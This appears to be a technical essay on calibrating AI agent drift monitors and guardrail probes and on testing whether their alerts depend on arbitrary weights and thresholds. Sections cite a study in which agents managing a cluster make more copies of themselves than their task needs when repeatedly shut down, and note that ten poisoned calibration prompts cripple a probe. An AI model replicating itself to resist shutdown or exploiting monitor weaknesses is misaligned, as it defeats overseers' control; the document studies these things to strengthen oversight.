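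An update to the underlying language model can have the same effect. Shire and Kim (2026) studied classifiers that read a model's internal activations and flag harmful prompts, in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model and kept the classifier and threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

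The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in these comparisons. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. A team that checked only the AUROC after an update would have missed the problem.

In the first set of nine comparisons, re-setting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. For an agent monitor, the equivalent is to rerun a stored set of normal tasks instead of using recent traffic, which may already have drifted.

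The stored prompts used to set the threshold also need protection from contamination. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones and reset the threshold, it flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Ten replacements are enough because the ten highest scores determine a threshold set to flag 1% of the stored prompts.

### When the calibration doesn't match the live comparison

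A builder can calibrate on clean, normal data and still get the false-alarm rate badly wrong if the calibration doesn't make the same comparison as the live monitor. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) simulates a monitor that represents an agent's written reasoning as a vector of 128 numbers. For the most critical agents, it measures drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the average of 500 vectors from validation and the average of the latest 100 vectors from live use.

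A common way to calibrate such a measure is to split the 500 validation vectors into halves many times, measure the distance between the two halves' averages each time, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those distances. A threshold set this way was meant to flag healthy agents 5% of the time, but it flagged them roughly 90% of the time.

The reason is the sample sizes. An average's random variance is inversely proportional to the number of vectors in it. Comparing two halves gives 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008, while the live comparison gives 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, so the typical distance between healthy averages is 50% larger in live use. This is enough to raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 90% because, with 128 dimensions, the distance varies little around its typical value. If the noise is equal in every direction, the 95th percentile from the half-splits is only about 21% above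 their mean, and about 94% of healthy live windows exceed it.

Narayanan and Nagaraj replace the half-split with a matched bootstrap, which uses the same sample sizes as the live monitor:

1. Draw 500 vectors at random from the validation set, putting each one back before the next draw, and average them.
2. Draw 100 vectors in the same way and average them.
3. Record the distance between the two averages.
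4. Repeat this 1,000 times and use the 95th percentile as the threshold.

With the new thresholds, all ten healthy agents in the simulation scored below their thresholds, and all seven agents with injected drift scored at least 3.3 times theirs. The half-split had made the opposite error for the least critical agents, which had 50 validation vectors and 100 live ones. It set their threshold too high, at 0.126 instead of about 0.052, and one drifted agent received only a mild warning.

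Ten healthy agents are too few to confirm the false-alarm rate, since even a true rate of 25% would produce no alarms in about 6% of tests of that size. The method also assumes independent cases, and Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that real data may be autocorrelated. Drawing blocks of consecutive cases would preserve some of that dependence.

Fernandez's tool-use signal could have the same problem. Two samples of 50 steps diverge by roughly 0.04 by chance, but this falls to about 0.02 when one of the samples has 300 steps. A threshold calibrated on 50-step samples would be too high for a monitor that averages over 300 steps.

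### Scores built from yes-or-no triggers

The alert threshold is harder to calibrate when the monitor turns each signal into a yes-or-no trigger before adding the triggers up. The credit-scoring monitor in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* does this with four signals. The test used a model trained on loans from 2008 and followed it for the next ten years.

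| Signal | Cutoff | Weight | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the model's scores | 0.25 | 1/6 | 0.052 | 0.243 | 0.489 |
| Shift in loan and borrower data | 0.25 | 1/3 | 1.001 | 1.402 | 1.647 |
| Uncertainty of predictions | 0.50 | 1/4 | 0.618 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| Shift in prediction confidence | 0.15 | 1/4 | 0.090 | 0.152 | 0.261 |
| Composite score | | | 0.583 | 0.833 | 1.000 |

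These weights allow only 11 different scores, and only three of them occurred in the ten years. Suppose the alert threshold is 0.70. Moving it to 0.60 or 0.80 doesn't change the alerts, because no year scored between those values. The alerts also stay the same if the weight on loan and borrower data is anywhere from 0 to almost 0.52, with the other weights rescaled in proportion. At 0.52, alerts appear for both 2009 and 2010.

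Small changes to the weights would not remove the 2011 alert, but a small change to one cutoff would. The shift in prediction confidence that year was 0.152, barely above its cutoff of 0.15. Raising that cutoff to 0.16 lowers the composite score to 0.583 and removes the alert. The shift in the model's scores was just below its cutoff of 0.25, and lowering that cutoff to 0.24 raises the composite to 1.000. A robustness test for a score like this has to vary the cutoffs as well as the weights.

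Poverty indices have the same form. *Measuring the depth of multidimensional poverty with ordinal data* (2026) describes the usual rule, which counts a person as poor if a weighted sum of yes-or-no deprivations reaches a cutoff. In *Estimating multidimensional poverty under incomplete data in North Macedonia* (2026), giving all 13 indicators equal weight left the poverty rate unchanged at 5.01%. The rate was 2.59% when the geographic indicators had a combined weight of one third, and 9.49% when they had two thirds. Halving the distance cutoffs raised the rate to 13.17%, a larger change than any of the alternative weights produced.

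A score that takes only certain values also limits which false-alarm rates are possible. If 3% of normal windows score at least 0.25, 0.5% score at least 0.333, and none score in between, no threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1%.

From 2012 onwards, all four triggers fired every year, so the score was 1.000 regardless of the weights. Adding artificial drift to the data changed the composite score only in 2011, although it raised the raw shift in loan and borrower data by as much as 1.84. The paper describes this as a stress test, since a real lender would normally retrain the model within ten years. Even so, a builder who uses triggers should keep the raw signals visible alongside the score.

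### Requiring repeated breaches

Many monitors raise an alert only after several breaches in a row, as Rath's index does. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) requires three consecutive breaches, because known sources tended to produce isolated breaches while new sources produced runs of them. Radar operators use a looser rule that requires $M$ breaches in the last $N$ readings.

Alerting only after three breaches in a row reduces false alerts, but smoothing removes most of this benefit. If normal windows are independent and each has a 5% chance of a breach, three particular windows in a row all breach in 0.0125% of cases. If neighbouring scores follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.85, as in Fernandez's monitor, the figure is about 1.7%. A builder should therefore calibrate the threshold by running the complete rule on normal sessions, instead of multiplying probabilities.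 The rule also delays every alert by at least two windows and misses any deviation that ends before the third.

A running sum can detect a small shift that lasts. Dubey uses one because slow drift makes each individual step look almost normal. In its standard form, the sum is

$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + S_t - m)$$

where $S_t$ is the latest score and $m$ a reference value. With Fernandez's original weights and $m$ halfway between the normal and drifted scores, at 0.183, each drifted score adds about 0.036 and each normal one subtracts about as much, down to a minimum of zero. The alert threshold now applies to $C_t$, so the builder has to calibrate it on normal runs of realistic length.

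The strength of the response can also depend on how long a warning persists. Narayanan and Nagaraj send an agent for human review when its drift exceeds the threshold, and take it offline if the drift exceeds 1.5 times the threshold or the warning stays unresolved too long (two days for the most critical agents). Most false alarms then take up some of a reviewer's time but don't interrupt the agent's work.

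## Why changing one weight at a time can mislead

After setting the weights and threshold, the builder needs to know whether a given alert depends on those choices. The usual test is a one-at-a-time sweep, in which the builder changes one choice, recalculates the result and restores the default before changing the next. Moving each choice one step up and one step down takes six calculations for three weights and 24 for twelve choices.

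The method is popular partly because its results are easy to interpret. If only one input has moved, any change in the output must come from that input, as Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) point out in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*. A sweep therefore shows how the result responds to each choice while the others stay at their defaults. If a small change to one weight removes an alert, that alone shows the alert is fragile. But it is a mistake to conclude that an alert is robust because no single change removed it.

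### A sweep of the tool drift alert

After tool drift, the shift in tool use is 0.2432 and mean action risk is 0.3465 in Fernandez's monitor. If we take the deviation in delegation depth as zero, the default weights give a score of 0.219, which is above the threshold of 0.20. Suppose a reviewer changes each weight by 20% in turn, then divides all three by their new total so that they still add up to 1. For example, raising the weight on depth from 0.25 to 0.30 brings the total to 1.05 and the score to 0.2186/1.05 = 0.208.

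| Weight changed | Score after a 20% cut | Score after a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in tool use | 0.216 | 0.220 |
| Mean action risk | 0.209 | 0.227 |
| Deviation in delegation depth | 0.230 | 0.208 |

All six scores are above 0.20, so the reviewer might well report that the alert is robust to 20% changes in the weights. But here are the scores when all three weights change by 20% together, again with rescaling:

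| Tool use | Action risk | Delegation depth | Score | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20% | +20% | +20% | 0.219 | Yes |
| +20% | +20% | −20% | 0.238 | Yes |
| +20% | −20% | +20% | 0.202 | Yes |
| +20% | −20% | −20% | 0.223 | Yes |
| −20% | +20% | +20% | 0.215 | Yes |
| −20% | +20% | −20% | 0.238 | Yes |
| −20% | −20% | +20% | 0.194 | No |
| −20% | −20% | −20% | 0.219 | Yes |

One of the eight settings loses the alert. (The first and last rows match the default because rescaling cancels any change that affects all the weights equally.)

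A little algebra shows why it is that one. With rescaled weights, the monitor raises an alert when

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i} \geq \theta, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \sum_i w_i (x_i - \theta) \geq 0$$

Each signal above the threshold pushes the score towards an alert, and each signal below it pushes the score away. In the tool drift case, tool use contributes 0.40 × 0.0432 = 0.0173, action risk contributes 0.35 × 0.1465 = 0.0513, and depth contributes 0.25 × (−0.20) = −0.0500. The total, 0.0186, is the margin by which the score exceeds the threshold. An unfavourable 20% change in a single weight reduces this margin by 0.0035 for tool use, 0.0103 for risk or 0.0100 for depth. None of these changes cancels the alert alone, but together they reduce the margin by 0.0237, which is more than enough. Changing only the risk and depth weights also cancels it, because the score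 falls to 0.198, below the threshold.

In the same example, changing one weight at a time makes the alert seem more robust than it is. Changed alone, the weight on risk would have to fall by 36%, or the weight on depth rise by 37%, to remove the alert. The weight on tool use could fall to zero and the score would still be 0.202. But if all three weights change together in the directions that lower the score, changes of 16% are enough to remove the alert. Setting the weights equal also removes it, and that takes joint changes of only about 23%.

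The delegation drift alert survives any combination of 20% changes to the weights. With depth at its cap and the other signals at their normal values, the margin is 0.197, and the worst combination reduces it by only 0.047, leaving the score at 0.342. The weights would have to change by 83% in the unfavourable direction to lose the alert. Both alerts would appear robust in a sweep that changes one weight at a time, but only this one is also robust to combined changes.

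Without rescaling, the sweep gives yet another result. Cutting the weight on tool use by 20% lowers the score to 0.199, and cutting the weight on risk lowers it to 0.194, so the score now falls below the alert threshold of 0.20 in two of the six tests. This is partly because cutting a weight without rescaling raises the effective threshold. When the first weight falls to 0.32, the weights add up to 0.92, and comparing that score with 0.20 is equivalent to rescaling it and comparing it with 0.217. Neither version is wrong, but a reviewer who reports a sweep should state which one they used, because the verdict here depends on it.

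### Where interactions come from

Choices interact when the effect of changing them together differs from the sum of their separate effects. In a weighted sum without rescaling, the weights do not interact. Adding 0.10 to the weight on tool use raises the tool drift score by 0.0243, whatever the other weights are.

Rescaling makes the effect of changing one weight depend slightly on the others. Raising the weight on depth by 20% lowers the default score by 0.0104, or by 0.0114 if the other two weights have already fallen by 20%. Adding up the three separate changes predicts a joint score of 0.196, close to the actual 0.194, so someone who kept the six scores and added the unfavourable changes would have spotted the problem.

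The threshold is a much bigger problem, because it turns the score into a yes-or-no decision. The three changes together remove the alert, even though none of them does so alone. A sweep that records only whether the alert still fires doesn't show how much of the margin each change used up.

Other parts of a monitor create interactions too. Suppose the monitor took the largest of the weighted signals instead of their sum. After tool drift, the largest would be action risk at 0.121, followed by tool use at 0.097. Cutting the weight on tool use by 30% would leave the maximum unchanged. Cutting the weight on action risk by 30% would lower the maximum only to 0.097, because tool use would then be the largest signal. Cutting both weights by 30% would lower it to 0.085.

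Products behave differently again. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether language-model agents that manage a server cluster make more copies of themselves than their task requires. Their risk score is

$$\text{risk} = \text{replication success rate} \times (\alpha \times \text{overuse rate} + \beta \times \text{normalised number of copies})$$

where the overuse rate is the share of trials with too many copies, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 by default. In a scenario in which the cluster keeps shutting down the agent's service, DeepSeek-V3 has a score of 0.81. Changing the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 would lower that by 0.054. But if the builder also replaced the replication success rate (90%) with the rate at which the agent completed the task (50%), the same change of weights would lower the score by only 0.030. The effect of a weight depends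 on the quantity outside the brackets.

A weight and its signal's scale also multiply each other's effects. If a builder raises both every tool's risk rating and the weight on mean risk by 20%, mean risk's contribution to an unrescaled sum rises by 44%.

When a rule counts breaches, testing one weight at a time can make an alert look more robust than it is, because an extra breach can keep the alert in place. For example, suppose a monitor raises an alert when at least two of the last three windows exceed the threshold, and in one session all three do. The first window exceeds it because of tool use and the second because of action risk. Lowering either weight alone removes one breach and leaves the alert in place, but lowering both removes the alert. Much the same can happen when a monitor alerts on either a weighted sum or an override, since the alert disappears only when neither condition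 holds.

*Qualixar OS* (2026), which describes software for coordinating AI agents, gives an example of a joint rule. The software tracks how far each AI judge's scores have moved from a reference distribution, and suspends a judge whose divergence exceeds 0.877. If at least half of the judges drift at once, it recalibrates all of them. Suppose there are four judges that normally stay within the limit. Altering one judge's reference at a time would never trigger a recalibration, because one judge is only a quarter of the total, but altering two at once could.

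### When a sweep is enough

Changing one weight at a time is enough when the result is linear in the weights, because each weight then has the same effect whatever the others are. This is true of a weighted sum's margin above a fixed threshold. The builder can calculate how much the least favourable value in each weight's range reduces the margin, then add the reductions. If the total is smaller than the margin, no combination of weights within those ranges can remove the alert. For this kind of score, the calculation is exact and takes no more work than an ordinary sweep.

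This calculation doesn't extend to every choice, because the separate effects may no longer add up to the combined effect once the builder also varies the scaling, the smoothing or the aggregation rule. And if the worst combination does remove the alert, the calculation doesn't show how many other combinations do.

A sweep is useful when an operator plans to change only one weight, because it shows how that change would affect the current alerts, and joint changes are irrelevant. The same applies to a monitor in which only one choice is really in doubt. Sweeps are also an easy way to find coding errors, such as a weight that should affect some sessions but affects none.

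### What happens if the threshold moves too

As with equal weights, resetting the threshold to a 1% false-alarm rate would restore the tool drift alert. In the setting that loses the alert, the new threshold would be about 0.178, below the drifted score of 0.194.

The lost alert still matters if the monitor's threshold stays fixed, as it may when the builder copies it from another system. *Qualixar OS* takes its threshold of 0.877 from AgentAssert, a framework for behavioural contracts that calibrated it on about 18,000 agent sessions, and also relies on that framework's sensitivity analysis. A copied threshold is equally strict only if both systems scale their scores the same way. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can reach 1 with base-2 logarithms but can't exceed 0.693 with natural ones, so a monitor that used natural logarithms with this threshold would never suspend a judge.

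Sweeps can also mislead when the threshold is reset. Take three independent signals, each standardised to have a standard deviation of 1, and a session in which tool use is 2.0 standard deviations above normal, action risk is 1.8 above and depth is normal. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the weighted sum is 1.43 and its standard deviation in normal sessions is 0.587. The session therefore scores 2.43 standard deviations above normal, which exceeds the threshold of 2.33 for a 1% false-alarm rate. Measuring the score in its own standard deviations is equivalent to resetting the threshold for each set of weights.

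Changing one weight at a time by 20% gives results between 2.34 and 2.52, so the alert still fires in all six tests. In three of the eight settings that change the weights together, it does not fire, and the lowest result is 2.20. The one-at-a-time tests were therefore misleading, even though the threshold was exactly right for each set of weights.

### The unexplored corners

Saltelli and Annoni gave a general argument against sweeps in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). Treat the range of each choice as one side of a cube, with each side of length 1 and the defaults at the centre. With three choices this is an ordinary cube, and with more it is the equivalent shape in more dimensions. A sweep moves from the centre towards one face at a time, so it never gets further than ½ from the centre. All its points therefore lie inside a sphere of radius ½ that just touches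 the faces. With $k$ choices, the sphere fills this share of the cube:

$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}}{2^k\,\Gamma(k/2 + 1)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For $k = 3$ this is $\pi/6$, or 52%.

| Choices | Share of the cube inside the sphere | Distance to a corner, in sphere radii | Number of corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 1.7 | 8 |
| 5 | 16% | 2.2 | 32 |
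| 10 | 0.25% | 3.2 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 0.03% | 3.5 | 4,096 |

Even these shares overstate the sweep's coverage, because it tests points along only a few lines inside the sphere. Twelve is a realistic number of choices. Fernandez's monitor has at least that many: three weights, the threshold, the smoothing factor, the length of the baseline period and six risk ratings for the tools.

Volume alone doesn't show that the unexplored region matters. Any finite set of points has zero volume, including a random sample of a thousand settings. If the result is linear, a handful of sweep points determine it everywhere, including in the remaining 99.97% of the cube. One might also object that a corner of a twelve-dimensional cube has all twelve choices at the edge of their ranges, which few builders would consider plausible.

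The geometry shows that a sweep provides no direct evidence about most combinations of weights. Whether those combinations matter depends on how the result behaves there. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a research news article from the Autonomous University of Barcelona, gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for particular combinations of inputs, which changing one input at a time would never reveal.

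If a 20% change in a weight counts as one radius, the nearest setting that loses the tool drift alert is 1.26 radii from the centre. Every such setting is therefore outside the sphere, even though the sphere fills over half of the cube when there are three choices.

An alert can also disappear at many corners, not just the most extreme one. Suppose a monitor has twelve choices whose effects add up. Moving any one of them to the unfavourable end of its range removes a quarter of an alert's margin, and moving it to the other end adds a quarter. In a sweep, the alert always keeps at least three quarters of its margin, so it looks very safe. But it disappears at 299 of the 4,096 corners, or about 7%, because at least nine of the twelve choices are unfavourable there. The objection that such corners are implausible is stronger when the effects are smaller. If each choice changed the margin by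 only a tenth, the alert would disappear only when all twelve were unfavourable.

### How often researchers rely on sweeps

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 papers, published between 2012 and 2017, that carried out a sensitivity or uncertainty analysis of a mathematical model. They started with the 20 most cited papers in each of 19 fields and discarded those that didn't qualify. Their abstract reports that 42% did not meet the elementary requirement of properly exploring the space of possible inputs.

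The same paper also reports a lower figure: 34% of the sensitivity analyses changed one input at a time, 41% used global methods, and 25% were unclear or absent. The 42% appears to come from the counts by field, which list 215 one-at-a-time analyses and 297 global ones. Those counts leave out the unclear cases and include a paper more than once if it belongs to several fields.

Changing one input at a time is a mistake only if the model is nonlinear. The 2017 preprint of the review identifies 57 papers, 20% of the total, that did this with a clearly nonlinear model. Another 125 were unclear about either the method or the model. Counting those as flawed raises the figure to 65%, and excluding them gives 37%. For demonstrated errors, 20% is probably the best figure, but the true number is likely higher because the reviewers could confirm that the model was linear in only 7 or 8% of cases.

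The much higher figure of 96% that UABDivulga reported for 2014 came from searching papers for the names of global methods. Saltelli and colleagues later explained that such a search misses simpler global methods, such as plotting the output of random runs against each input. It also counts some papers that use the term "sensitivity analysis" for something else.

The review doesn't cover AI monitors, but its criterion applies easily to them. An alert is by construction a nonlinear function of the weights, so a sweep that checks only whether the alert still fires is the kind the review criticises. Some of the reasons it gives for why modellers change one input at a time probably apply too. Modellers often trust their defaults and don't want to move far from them, and changing everything at once is more likely to crash a model. (The reviewers count this as an advantage, because the crash reveals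 a bug.) A full analysis can also produce an inconveniently wide range of results, and a company that sells a monitor may not want to publish that many of its alerts depend on arbitrary weights.

### Tests of rankings and tests of alerts

Some recent work on AI agents does test changes to more than one weight at a time. In *AgentPulse*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) score 50 agents on benchmark performance, adoption, community sentiment and the health of the surrounding software ecosystem, with weights of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. When they changed one weight by 10 percentage points and adjusted the others in proportion, no agent moved by more than one rank. They then changed two weights at once by 5 points each, in all 24 combinations of pairs and directions. No agent moved by more than two ranks, and no score changed by more than 0.025.

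Testing joint changes as well is better than only changing one weight at a time. The joint changes shifted ranks more than the single ones did, even though each step was half the size. But a shift of one rank can still matter. In the paper's list of leading coding agents, Claude Code scores 0.602 and Cline scores 0.585. Based on the published component scores, raising the weight on adoption by 10 points would give Claude Code 0.571 and Cline 0.581, so the leader would change.

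Stable ranks are also weak evidence that alerts are stable. If a change of weights raises or lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but a score could still cross its alert threshold. Gao and colleagues have no alert threshold and didn't set out to test one. A change of 0.025 is small in their ranking, but a drop of that size would take the tool drift score below its threshold, which it exceeds by 0.019.

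The self-replication scores of Zhang and colleagues make the difference easier to see. In their load-balancing scenario, GPT-4o made too many copies in only 1 of 10 trials but created 38 copies in total, while o4-mini made too many in 6 of 10 and created 32. The published scores imply that the normalised number of copies is about 1 for both models. Their risk scores under three sets of weights would then be:

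| Weight on overuse rate | Weight on number of copies | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 (default) | 0.5 (default) | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The order of the two models never changes, so a test of rankings would show no difference. But if an operator had set an alert at 0.50, GPT-4o would trigger it with the second and third sets of weights but not with the first.

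## Varying all the choices together to see how often alerts change

A more reliable test is to change all the uncertain choices at once, many times, and count how often the alert decision changes. The flip rate is the share of plausible settings under which the decision differs from the one made under the deployed settings. The test usually takes little computing. Deciding which settings are plausible is harder, and the range chosen can change the flip rate a great deal.

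### The procedure

1. List the choices that somebody could reasonably have made differently: the weights, the scaling, the aggregation rule, the threshold and the time window.
2. Give each choice a defensible range before looking at any results.
3. Draw a value for every choice at random. Together, these values make one complete setting.
4. Rerun the monitor with that setting on logged cases, including both normal sessions and incidents, and record which cases get an alert.
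5. Repeat this with at least 1,000 settings, using the same settings for every case.
6. For each case, calculate the share of settings that change the decision.

If $A_0(c)$ is the deployed decision for case $c$ and $A_j(c)$ is the decision under setting $j$, the flip rate over $N$ settings is

$$F(c) = \frac{\text{number of settings with } A_j(c) \neq A_0(c)}{N}$$

For Fernandez's monitor, the list might look like this. The ranges are only illustrations.

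| Choice | Deployed value | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | Each up to 20% higher or lower, then rescaled |
| Scaling of action risk | Mean risk itself | Mean risk itself, or its rise above normal |
| Aggregation rule | Weighted sum | Weighted sum, or mean of the top two signals |
| Threshold | 0.20 | Any that gives a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to 2% |
| Smoothing factor | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
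| Baseline length | 50 steps | 50 to 200 steps |

A range for a weight is defensible if a colleague could argue for any value in it without knowing which alerts would change. In *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2018) start from an agreed minimum and maximum for each weight. Agreeing on these limits is often easier than agreeing on the weight itself. Two reviewers who can't decide between 0.25 and 0.35 for delegation depth may both accept a range of 0.15 to 0.45.

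Some choices, such as the scaling method and the aggregation rule, aren't numbers, so the OECD handbook uses random numbers to select among the options. In its example, one random number selects which of 20 experts' weights to use. This keeps the disagreement between experts, which averaging their weights would hide. The builder has to leave out combinations that make no sense, such as a geometric mean of standardised signals, because standardised values can be negative.

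If only the weights change, stored signals are enough to recalculate every score, but changing the time window or the risk ratings requires the original log of tool calls. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a store, recalculated its scores from stored components. It did not recalculate its pass rates, because it had calibrated the pass thresholds for the default weights. This was sensible because, under three sets of weights, the number of its seven models with an average score of at least 0.60 would have been three, six or one, even though the top four kept their order.

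The flip rate for each case matters more than the overall average. Suppose a log has 1,000 sessions and 20 alerts. If ten of those alerts disappear in 40% of settings and nothing else changes, the overall flip rate is only 0.4%, even though half the alerts are fragile. Counting lost and new alerts separately also helps, since they have different consequences.

### An exact check at the corners

Random draws can miss a rare combination of weights, but a weighted sum can be checked exactly. With the signals fixed, the score changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the possible weights. Over a region with straight edges, the highest and lowest scores therefore lie at corners. If every corner gives the same decision, every setting inside the region does too. The check also works for rescaled weights, because the alert condition from the previous section is linear in the weights.

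Suppose reviewers accept any set of weights that adds up to 1 and keeps each weight within 0.10 of Fernandez's default. These sets form a hexagon, and each of its six corners is the default set with 0.10 of weight moved from one signal to another.

| Case | Lowest corner score | Highest corner score | Result at a threshold of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool drift | 0.184 | 0.253 | Depends on the weights |
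| Delegation drift | 0.312 | 0.482 | Always an alert |
| Normal work | 0.122 | 0.172 | Never an alert |

(As before, the delegation drift scores use the normal values of tool use and risk, because Fernandez doesn't give their final values.)

When each weight has its own range and the monitor rescales them afterwards, the region is a box. It has 8 corners for three weights and 4,096 for twelve, which is still very little work. With 30 weights, it has over a billion. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the extremes of a linear formula under linear constraints, avoids listing them. For weights that add up to 1, it solves

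$$\text{minimise } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad l_i \leq w_i \leq u_i, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest weights allowed. A second run finds the maximum. The builder can add other linear constraints, for instance that tool use must have at least as much weight as action risk. With only minimum and maximum weights, no special software is needed. To find the lowest score, start every weight at its minimum and give the remaining weight to the lowest signals first, up to their limits.

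*A2Z GameSpec-Bench* (2026) uses the corner check to compare nine coding agents on how faithfully they build games from written designs. It combines three scores, from inspecting the source code, replaying set scenarios and playing the game. The difference between two agents' combined scores is linear in the weights, so checking the three corners settles whether any weights could reverse their order. No weights could reverse the order of 30 of the 36 pairs, and this rose to 34 pairs when each score had to have a weight of at least 1/6. In a monitor, the same check compares a combined score with the alert threshold instead of with another agent's score.

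Checking the corners can show that an alert changes, but not how often. When the three default weights vary by up to 20%, one of the eight corners loses the tool drift alert, as described in the previous section, but only 0.8% of the settings in that range lose it. A random sample of 100 settings would include none of them about 45% of the time, so it is worth running both the corner check and random sampling.

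The corner check covers only the weights. If the scaling or time window also varies, the builder has to repeat the check for each alternative. If the threshold changes with the weights, the condition is usually no longer linear, so sampling is the safer test.

### Three alerts across all possible weights

With three signals, we can calculate the flip rate exactly. Each set of non-negative weights that adds up to 1 corresponds to a point in a triangle. At each corner, one signal has all the weight, so the score equals that signal. We assume that all points are equally likely and the threshold stays at 0.20.

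After tool drift, the scores at the corners are 0.2432 for tool use, 0.3465 for action risk and 0 for delegation depth, so only the depth corner is below the threshold of 0.20. Along the edge from the depth corner to the tool-use corner, the score reaches the threshold 0.20/0.2432, or 82.2%, of the way. Along the edge from the depth corner to the risk corner, it reaches the threshold 0.20/0.3465, or 57.7%, of the way.

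A straight line between those two points separates the weights that miss the drift from those that detect it. It cuts off a small triangle that shares an angle with the large one. The ratio of their areas is the product of the two fractions:

$$0.822 \times 0.577 = 0.475$$

About 47% of all possible weightings therefore miss the tool drift. The same calculation works whenever one corner is on the opposite side of the threshold from the other two.

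| Case | Corner on its own | Fractions of the two edges | Share of weightings that change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool drift | Delegation depth | 0.822 and 0.577 | 47% lose the alert |
| Delegation drift | Tool use | 0.510 and 0.059 | 3% lose the alert |
| Normal work | Action risk | 0.490 and 0.194 | 9% raise an alert |

The flip rate measures how often a different choice of weights would change the alert, not the probability that the alert is wrong. In the tool drift case, the simulation did change the agent's behaviour, and a different choice of weights would have hidden that change 47% of the time.

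### Sampling weights that add up to 1

The areas are harder to calculate with more signals, so builders usually sample combinations of weights. A grid is the simplest approach. With steps of 0.1, there are 66 combinations for three weights and 352,716 for twelve.

Agbedo and Qu (2026), in *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, used a grid to test a composite score for security procedures. They compared two ways of handling policy changes recommended by an AI system: a procedure that checks each change against explicit rules, and a scripted imitation of human operators. They scored both on traceability, accountability, completeness of the audit record and reliable rollback in 36 simulated scenarios. With equal weights, the rule-based procedure averaged 0.972 and the scripted operators 0.720.

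They then recalculated the difference for all 286 combinations of the four weights in steps of 0.1, and it ranged from 0.056 (rollback alone) to 0.500 (traceability alone). Putting all the weight on each component in turn would therefore have given the same range with only four calculations. Since the rule-based procedure had the higher average on all four components, no non-negative weights could have reversed the result.

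This is good evidence that the direction of the average doesn't depend on the weights, but it's little help in judging single cases. In one scenario, the rule-based procedure correctly refused an unauthorised change but kept no record of it, and scored 0.464 lower than the scripted operators. Agbedo and Qu also acknowledge that their components overlap and that some scoring rules differed between the two procedures, and changing the weights can't fix either problem.

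Grids also include many extreme settings, which can distort a flip rate. Of the 286 combinations, 202 give at least one component no weight. On the 66-point grid for Fernandez's monitor, 47% of weightings miss the tool drift, which matches the exact answer. But 9% miss the delegation drift, compared with an exact figure of 3%, and 12% raise an alert on normal work, compared with 9%.

Random sampling avoids this if the weightings are drawn uniformly across the triangle. A common mistake is to draw three numbers evenly between 0 and 1 and divide each by their total. This produces too many weightings near the middle of the triangle, and would give a flip rate of 53% for tool drift instead of 47%.

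The usual solution is the Dirichlet distribution, which generates positive numbers that add up to 1. It has one parameter for each weight, and setting all of them to 1 makes every weighting equally likely. To centre the draws on the default weights instead, the builder multiplies each default $m_i$ by a concentration $c$ and uses the results as the parameters. The average weight is then $m_i$, and its standard deviation is

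$$\sqrt{\frac{m_i(1 - m_i)}{c + 1}}$$

A higher concentration $c$ means more confidence in the default weights. The weight on tool use averages 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.11 when $c = 20$ and 0.05 when $c = 100$.

If the weights also have limits, the builder can discard draws that break them. When that would discard nearly every draw, hit-and-run sampling is more efficient. It starts from an allowed point, picks a random direction and jumps to a random allowed point along that line. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) uses it to sample from regions defined by linear constraints.

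### The answer depends on the assumed range

Treating all weightings as equally likely is a strong assumption, because it gives weights near 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 the same probability as weights near 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The table shows how the results change under narrower assumptions, with the threshold still at 0.20.

| Weights considered plausible | Tool drift missed | Delegation drift missed | Alert on normal work |
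|---|---|---|---|
| Each within 20% of its default, then rescaled | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Dirichlet around the defaults, $c = 100$ | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Each within 50% of its default, then rescaled | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Dirichlet around the defaults, $c = 20$ | 25% | Under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| All weightings equally likely | 47% | 3% | 9% |

A flip rate of 0.8% or 47% for the tool drift alert therefore means very little without the range. The comparison between cases is more stable, since the tool drift alert flips most often in every row.

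*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) tested 10,000 random weightings of the six benchmarks in the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 language models. The leading model changed in 38% of draws when all weightings were equally likely. Raising the Dirichlet parameter for each benchmark from 1 to 10, which keeps the weights closer to equal, reduced the figure to 12%. Lowering the parameter to 0.1 increased it to 63%.

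The choice of benchmarks also affected the ranking more than the weights did. Removing one benchmark that almost duplicated another moved the leading model to fourth place. A builder who isn't sure that a signal belongs in the score should therefore vary whether it is included, along with the other choices.

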